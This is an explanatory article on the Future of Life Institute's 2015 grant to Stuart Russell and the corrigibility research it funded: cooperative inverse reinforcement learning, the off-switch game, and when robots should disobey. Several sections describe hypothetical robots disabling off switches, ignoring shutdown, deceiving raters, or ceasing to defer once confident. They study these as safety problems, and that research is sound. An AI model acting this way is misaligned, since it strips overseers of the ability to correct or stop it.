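# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to Stuart Russell for value alignment and moral metareasoning

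## The 2015 grant and the problem it was meant to address

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $342,727 to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence. The grant was for research on how a machine can learn what people want by watching what they do, and how this changes when both people and machines have limited time to think. FLI's public record of the award, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, takes its title from the project. Most of the money for the grant round came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

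### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. It held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) gives the aim as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*, 79 people came, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the whole meeting. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI and a document setting out research priorities. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Elon Musk advised, reported that Musk attended. On 15 January, Musk promised FLI $10 million for a research programme. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk as saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that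 he agreed with them.

FLI opened its call for proposals a week later, on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first wave, for projects of up to three years. Proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI also wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone, and told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be unlikely to suit the National Science Foundation or corporate research funders.

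Selection took two rounds. Researchers first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. FLI's reviewers screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, which outside experts reviewed confidentially. A panel met in late June to decide the awards. It included Dario Amodei, who was then advising a second funder, Open Philanthropy, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

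Nearly 300 applicants had requested a total of $105 million. FLI awarded 37 grants: 32 for research projects, four for conferences or education, and one of $1.5 million for a policy centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell's was the largest of the 32 research grants and more than twice their average of about $149,000. This is a little surprising, because FLI had pressed finalists to keep their budgets down. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces an email in which FLI predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a still higher rate for $100,000 ones.

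### Who paid, and how much

Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted roughly equal sums each year, so any project lasting only one or two years would leave part of the later money unallocated.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had followed the applications and thought that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and after the June panel it settled on $1,186,000. Its staff also helped stretch some shorter projects over three years to fit Musk's terms. GiveWell named Russell's project as one of several promising approaches to teaching machines what people value, but neither funder's published account attributes the Berkeley award to a particular donor. GiveWell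 also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, although FLI hoped to pay for research that nobody else would.

FLI has published different totals for the round. Its programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Its announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives "about $7 million", and its 2015 annual report gives both $7 million and $7.1 million. The 37 recommended amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000, so the higher figures may describe the money available and the lower ones the money awarded, though FLI does not explain the difference.

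FLI recommended $342,727 for Russell's own grant, but no FLI record shows how much Berkeley received. FLI advised a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund paid the universities. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists 1 September 2015 as the due date for the first money and 31 August 2018 as the end of multi-year projects. But Open Philanthropy later explained, in a review of the round, that the multi-year awards went out as a series of one-year grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) told applicants that a committee would read each year's progress report and might end a grant, cut it, continue it or offer more. The final sum could therefore have been lower or higher than $342,727.

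FLI's later accounts do not settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) puts total spending for 2016 at $2.6 million, and its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts the 2017 total at $2 million. Most of the spending in both years was for the 37 teams, but neither report breaks it down by team. The summary of FLI's tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* has only yearly totals. Since the community foundation made the grants, an itemised payment to Berkeley would most likely appear in the foundation's own filings.

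The grant was $342,727 over three years, or about $114,000 a year. The call allowed applicants to spend the money on salaries for students and postdoctoral researchers, release from teaching, and modest travel and equipment. Universities could keep at most 15% for overheads. FLI told finalists that because of this cap, its money would buy noticeably more research than the same amount from a federal agency.

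### Russell's ties to the funder

Russell was already on FLI's scientific advisory board when Musk's gift became public in January 2015. So was Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist then at the University of Padova, who had joined that month. She later won $275,000, the second-largest of the research awards.

Russell had also helped write the research priorities document with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who later helped run the competition. FLI attached the document to the call and told applicants that it wanted research of the kind described there. Russell therefore helped define the work FLI would fund, then applied to do some of it. This overlap was hard to avoid in a field with so few established researchers, but it makes the safeguards worth examining.

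Neither the call nor the FAQ contains a rule on conflicts of interest. FLI followed the usual academic practice of keeping reviewers' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether members of the advisory board took part in the review or recused themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page now links to a *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which the board adopted nearly nine years after the awards. The policy requires directors, officers and committee members to disclose a possible conflict and leave the room before the vote. It does not mention scientific advisers, and it does not show what FLI did in 2015.

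Open Philanthropy disclosed more about its own staff's ties to applicants. Its August 2015 account listed friendships, past jobs and even a shared house. Its representatives attended the June panel meeting and thought the recommendations consistently followed the quality of the proposals. This is some evidence that the review was fair, though it comes from a co-funder. There is no evidence that Russell helped judge the Berkeley proposal, and no published record of a recusal.

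### The King Midas problem

Value alignment means making a machine's objective match what the people it serves want. Russell likes to explain the difficulty with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food, his drink and his family. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) gives a household example, in which an owner who has forgotten to buy meat asks a robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat. The robot pursued its objective without malfunctioning, but the objective left out something the owner never thought to mention.

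Russell doubts that anyone knows how to write better objectives, and concludes that the robot should learn what people care about by watching and interacting with them. A spoken request then becomes evidence of what the person wants, and the robot can weigh it against everything else it has seen the person do.

To turn this into mathematics, AI researchers use a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. If R(s) is the score for being in situation s, an agent that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

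R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to make this total as high as possible, on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies R and the machine finds the behaviour that earns the most. In a 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell proposed running the problem backwards: given the behaviour, find the R. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL.

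*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They first assumed that the observer knows how each action changes the situation and what the agent does in every situation. A reward function fits the behaviour if, in every situation, the agent's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would. Ng and Russell found that far too many reward functions pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, since every behaviour then earns the same reward. They therefore preferred reward functions under which departing from the observed behaviour would lose the agent the most expected reward, and added a penalty that favours small and simple rewards. This gives usable answers, but the preference is the researchers' choice and does not follow from the data.

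IRL in this form also assumes that the observed agent acts optimally, but people do not. Owain Evans, whose Oxford project won $227,212 in the same FLI round, pointed out that people procrastinate and plan routes worse than mapping software does. If a driver took a slow road, an algorithm that assumed perfect planning would infer that the driver preferred it.

### What the proposal set out to do

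Russell's proposal approached these human shortcomings through two ideas about limited thinking. *Metareasoning* is deciding what to think about and for how long, given that thinking takes time. A chess player with two minutes on the clock does this when choosing which move to examine. An agent meets the standard of *bounded optimality* if it does as well as any program could on the same hardware in the same time, even if a faster machine could do better.

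In plain words, the proposal had four objectives:

1. Build a mathematical framework in which basic questions about value alignment have precise answers.
2. Develop methods for aligning a machine's values with people's, and experiment with them. This was to include machines whose values are only implicit in how they work, with no written objective to inspect.
3. Find out how the loss to a person depends on how well the machine's values match theirs and on how good the machine is at making decisions.
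4. Work out what the limited computing power of both people and machines means for value alignment.

The worry behind the project is clearest in its research aim about loss. Making a machine better at decisions helps people, possibly a great deal, if the machine has the right objective, but may leave them worse off if it has the wrong one. For example, a robot with a mistaken idea of what counts as dinner would only spoil a meal if it were clumsy, but could catch and cook the cat if it were competent.

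Russell proposed extending inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. The extension had to account for the different actions people and machines can take, and for variation in people's motives. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley published the game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The phrase "moral metareasoning" appears only in the title. The technical abstract uses the term "rational metareasoning", and neither it nor the plain-language summary explains what the moral kind would be. The summary does support a reading with two parts. The first is how long a machine that can reason about what people want should deliberate over the right course of action when it also needs to act quickly. The second is how a machine that reasons better than people should interpret them. For example, a machine that assumed people were perfect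 reasoners might conclude from their failure to cure cancer that they do not much mind the disease.

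## 2016 to 2017: learning what a person wants and accepting being switched off

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined the cooperative game promised in Russell's proposal and worked out some of its consequences. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote it with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. The same four then used the game to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off.

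### Two problems with learning by watching

The obvious way to use IRL for value alignment is to have a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this. The first is that a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot always aim to maximise the person's reward, and use what it observes only to improve its estimate of that reward.

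The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that assuming people act optimally also gets in the way of teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor coffee teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, while a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup, even if the first one was undrinkable. Standard IRL doesn't allow any of this, because the person only demonstrates and the robot only watches.

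### The CIRL game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes the human and the robot two players on the same team. A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after their two actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants
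- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know
- γ, the discount on later rewards

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

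The robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, even without instructions to do so, because a robot that knows more about θ can earn more reward for the team. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model of a machine helping with a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment and so could not capture a human's reasons for teaching.

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, since each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see but not θ, can replace the two players. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "pick up the cup if you want coffee, and otherwise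 wait", which the human applies using θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the coordinator can match the expected reward of any pair of strategies in the original game.

The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ. It does not need to remember the whole history of the game, because past actions affect the future only through the current state, which both players can see, and through what the robot learns from them about θ.

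This result is limited in practice because a real person and a real robot cannot agree on a complete joint strategy in advance, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Applying it also takes a lot of computation because the coordinator has to search through every possible rule for the human. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by calculating the human's best action directly. Their method solved a small cooking game about 3,500 times faster and did not have to assume that the human is perfectly rational.

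### Paperclips, staples and teaching

A two-step example shows why a person who knows that a robot is learning should not just act as efficiently as possible. The person first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot initially treats every value as equally likely.

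If θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples score 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, while one of each scores 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. But a robot using IRL would then infer that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first step but gains 4.1 on the second.

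The same calculation shows when this sacrifice is worthwhile. Counting both players' output, making two staples leads to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. An efficient human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This example proves the paper's theorem that a human's best response to a robot running IRL can violate the assumption IRL depends on.

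Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulation where a robot moved around a grid with some areas worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using the reward function it had inferred. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to follow a path that better matched what the robot would expect to see under the true reward function. In one example, it visited both valuable areas.

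They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with rewards that depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost because of its mistaken inference, and two measures of how far that inference was from the truth. The F statistics were above 962, where about 4 would pass a conventional significance test. But the teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

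The cooking game of Malik and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. The human wants either a sandwich or soup, and the two recipes share some ingredients. In the CIRL solution, a human who wants soup reaches for tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it that the human does not want soup. The CIRL pair always made the right dish, while a pair using IRL failed up to half the time. In a further test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught the robot. Without teaching, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the human also made mistakes. A small pilot study, reported as very preliminary, suggested that real people do teach robots.

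### The off-switch game

Russell summarizes the shutdown problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective would change that incentive.

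In their game a robot is considering some act that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human can press the switch or let it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot act |
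|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes the act and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who lets the robot act when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the expected value of max(U, 0). The better of the robot's other two moves is worth max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the expected value of U, and waiting is always worth at least as much. So a robot that serves a rational human never loses by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly gains, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the act is a good idea.

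Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its act being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational human to decide is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability e. Waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only to a human who errs less often than it does. A robot that was 95% sure that its action was right would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also models human error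 with a fixed probability that the human acts rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 10, the human errs about 48% of the time when the act is worth +1 or −1, about 27% of the time at ±10, and less than once in 20,000 times at ±100. The assumption is generous, since people also make serious mistakes about important things. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues soon studied versions without it in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

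For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives an exact formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the act rises with U, so it measures how well the human's choices track what is good for them. A correction is when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better to wait when it is unsure and the human is perceptive, but not when it is confident and the human is unreliable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the Berkeley group returned to when a robot should follow a fallible person's orders.

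Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

### When a robot would stop deferring

The main theorem also assumes that the robot reasons correctly about what the human's behaviour reveals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if it does not. In one of Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely kinds of person it serves. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the person orders, and ignores an instruction to shut down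 partway through. The disaster happens in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can earn 0.9 on average, with 1 when the software is sound and 0 when they have to switch the robot off. Hard-coding still fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where it can be stopped. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small part that engineers can check, so that it still works if they get the robot's reward function or starting beliefs wrong.

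Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that supported Carey's research, makes a broader objection known as "fully updated deference". A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to learn, and it can learn more if it stays on. Its best plan may be to resist shutdown, study people until there is nothing more worth learning, and then act on its conclusion. If its way of inferring what people want from their behaviour is flawed, the conclusion will be wrong, and the robot will no longer have a reason to defer.

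Russell answered this in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one zero probability from the start. If they had ruled out the true objective but allowed one that was 0.1% different, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also argued that continuing to observe is an act people might object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot should ask first unless it is sure that observing is harmless. Yudkowsky replied that the robot does not need to become certain. It stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to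 end up far from human values.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a robot could be wrong about people in a way that no evidence would correct. The 2016 paper left room for the objection. In its game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. This is a serious limitation because the theorem assumes that the designers have not made a mistake, and people most need an off switch when they have. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the result applies only to an AI already trying to serve a human, and that building one is an open problem.

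The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

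If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which earns the pair 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. The user gains from this as long as the payoffs are right, but a designer who wanted the switch as a safeguard against wrong payoffs would lose some protection.

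Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less, so keeping people better informed is a less dependable remedy than it sounds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead replaces the single shared reward with a small set of utilities, which guarantees that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of this game.

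### Larger games and language models

Researchers now usually call CIRL games assistance games, and much recent work is on solving larger ones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. A standard reinforcement learning method failed, mostly because it learned that placing blocks was risky and so built almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the design and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan.

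A simulated builder in Minecraft needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of it. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about 4 actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a player removed one or two. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, although the reward in Minecraft is unusually easy to define, as a count of correct and incorrect blocks.

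In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied a game that a human and a machine play many times while the human's wishes change. They gave the first efficient learning methods that guarantee that, over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

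*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that is easy to solve because one well-chosen human action reveals the goal. Its example also connects teaching with the ability to correct a robot. A human and a robot are building one of two block shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only good next move for the first shape but one of two equally good moves for the second, so an IRL robot that sees this move doubles its odds for the first shape. If the robot initially gave the first shape a 30% probability, the move raises that to only about 46%, and the robot builds the second shape whatever the human does. A robot that expects the human to be teaching can treat the same move as a deliberate signal and build the right shape.

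Developers usually train language models such as chatbots to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and the model learns to score highly on it. Like CIRL, RLHF learns a reward function from people instead of relying on one written by hand. But in RLHF the person rates answers instead of acting as a fellow player, and the model has little reason to stay unsure about what a particular user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions and rewards answers that fool the people rating them. Their Minecraft study does not test this directly, because it compared their assistant with imitation rather than full RLHF.

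They did outline how an assistance game could train a language model. Each message would be a move, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about anything unclear, and would gain nothing by merely convincing the user that it had succeeded. For a coding assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed.

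## 2016 to 2017: human error and the cost of thinking

The Future of Life Institute's reports for 2016 and 2017 list 11 research papers under Russell's grant. Two are the CIRL and off-switch papers. Of the other nine, four are on human psychology, three on faster planning and learning by machines, one on teamwork between people and robots, and one on when a robot should disobey an imperfect person. Most of these nine belong to the less familiar half of the proposal, on the limited reasoning of people and machines.

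### When thinking is worth the cost

In 1991, Russell and Eric Wefald put the benefit of thinking and its cost into one quantity, the *value of computation*. For a single computation c, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it in essentially this way:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost(c)

E means the average over everything the agent might find out. If the result is positive, the computation is worth doing.

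Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain, and option B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. An agent that has to choose now should take A, because B is worth only 8 on average. If it works out B's value first, it will take B and get 16 half the time, and take A and get 10 the other half. This raises its average from 10 to 13, so the thinking is worthwhile if it uses up less than 3 in value. But if A were worth 17, working out B's value would be pointless, because the agent would take A either way.

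Judging computations one at a time can be misleading. Suppose B pays 16 if two facts are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise, and each fact is as likely to be true as false. Checking one fact leaves B's average at 8 and seems worthless, but checking both is again worth 3 before costs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines a computation's value as the benefit of doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This makes thinking a planning problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs, each computation has a cost, and the payoff comes only when the agent stops thinking and acts.

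Solving this second problem exactly can be harder than making the original decision. Bounded optimality partly avoids this difficulty. It compares whole programs, as *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) explains, and a designer can make that comparison in advance, when there is more time.

### Why people might think both fast and slow

People seem to divide their mental effort fairly sensibly, even though exact metareasoning is out of reach. *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017) explores one way they might do it. A person could choose among a few ready-made systems that do different amounts of thinking, instead of weighing every possible computation. Psychologists' "dual-process" theories propose two such systems, one fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas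 Griffiths, all then at Berkeley, asked how many systems a bounded-optimal agent should have and what they should be like.

They studied a single choice between two alternatives, and then planning over several steps with uncertain results. The best number of systems depended on how varied the environment was and how much effort it took to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate, as dual-process theories propose.

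An example, not taken from the paper, shows why both factors matter. Suppose a correct answer scores 10 points. A quick guess has no penalty, and is always right on easy problems but only 40% of the time on hard ones. Careful thought is always right but loses 3 points for the time it takes. If half the problems are easy, either system alone averages 7 points. Using the better system for each problem scores 10 on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, for an average of 8.5. Having both is worthwhile if the penalty for working out which kind of problem it is stays below 1.5 points. If all the problems are hard, adding the quick system doesn't improve the score.

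In a later journal version, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, the same three researchers argued that people's two systems may reflect this trade-off. They showed that having two systems can be rational, but not that this is why people have them. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, proposed a different reason for having two systems, which is that a simple process alongside a complex one lets an agent describe its own behaviour more compactly. They applied one model based on this idea to findings on self-control, learning from rewards, and judgement.

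Such research is useful for value alignment because it helps interpret people's mistakes. Someone who grabs the wrong jar in a hurry may have cared about the choice, but not enough to spend longer on it. A robot that accounted for this would infer less about the person's preferences from the mistake than one that assumed careful thought. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths modelled the person but did not build a robot that infers preferences in this way.

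The other three psychology papers are less closely related to the proposal. Amitai Shenhav and colleagues described mental effort as something people allocate rationally. David Bourgin and colleagues found that the structure of people's goals predicts how well they perform. Paul Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths studied how people learn from experience which ways of thinking work well, a process called metacognitive reinforcement learning, and how rewards and feedback can improve it.

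Lieder continued this line of research in a doctoral thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018). Lieder found that a computer tutor improved people's planning more than practice without feedback did, and that the improvement carried over to harder problems. Lieder also estimated that human decision-making is on average at most 88% as good as it could be within people's mental limits. A robot using IRL would therefore still misread people if it assumed they made the best possible use of limited time and brainpower.

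### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is the closest of the nine papers to the proposal. The robot's uncertainty about the person was assumed in the off-switch game, whereas here the robot has to infer the person's wishes from their orders, some of which are mistakes.

In each round, the robot can take one of several actions, and each action has features φ₁, φ₂, …, such as speed or comfort. The action's reward is θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, where the weights θ describe how much the person cares about each feature and are known only to the person. The person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. As in the off-switch game, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the action's reward and a larger β again means more mistakes.

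Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. They proved that if the second robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake.

The second robot's advantage comes from having many orders to learn from. Suppose someone who always prefers tea presses the coffee button by mistake one morning in ten. An obedient robot will go on bringing coffee one morning in ten, while a robot that learns will eventually bring tea every time. The learning robot can do better only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only if the order is the best one. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot can eventually improve on obedience,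 but the longer it takes to learn, because the orders are poorer evidence of what the person wants.

Their simulations used 10 actions, 10 features, randomly drawn weights and β = 2. The robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the person's orders so far most probable. This robot is very obedient at first, when it has little evidence about the weights. If the size of the weights is limited, it follows the person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient at that stage.

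These results assume that the robot's model of the person is right. Misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change which actions the maximum-likelihood robot prefers, because a different β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. The same mistake can mislead the theoretically optimal robot, which uses β to decide how heavily to weigh the person's orders against its own starting beliefs.

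Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious. If the tea drinker really wants coffee after a bad night, and the robot's model ignores sleep, the robot will treat a sincere request as a slip. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots obey more than they needed to, but those robots eventually gained the full advantage. Designers are therefore safer including too many features than too few.

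Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to notice missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been the first. With a complete model it nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this method did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. But the check can catch only orders that the robot's model cannot explain. It could miss the problem with the tea drinker, because a robot whose model leaves out sleep can still explain a single order for coffee as a liking for coffee.

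Another limitation is that the model treats human mistakes as random, so they tend to cancel out. Someone who procrastinates, however, makes the same kind of mistake every day, and more data could then make the robot more confident of the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledged that real people do not err this way, and recommended that robots lean towards obedience until the models improve. The paper still contributes substantially to the proposal's third and fourth objectives by showing how the loss to a person depends on the person's mistakes and the robot's. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots, cites the paper.

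### Planning, learning and teamwork

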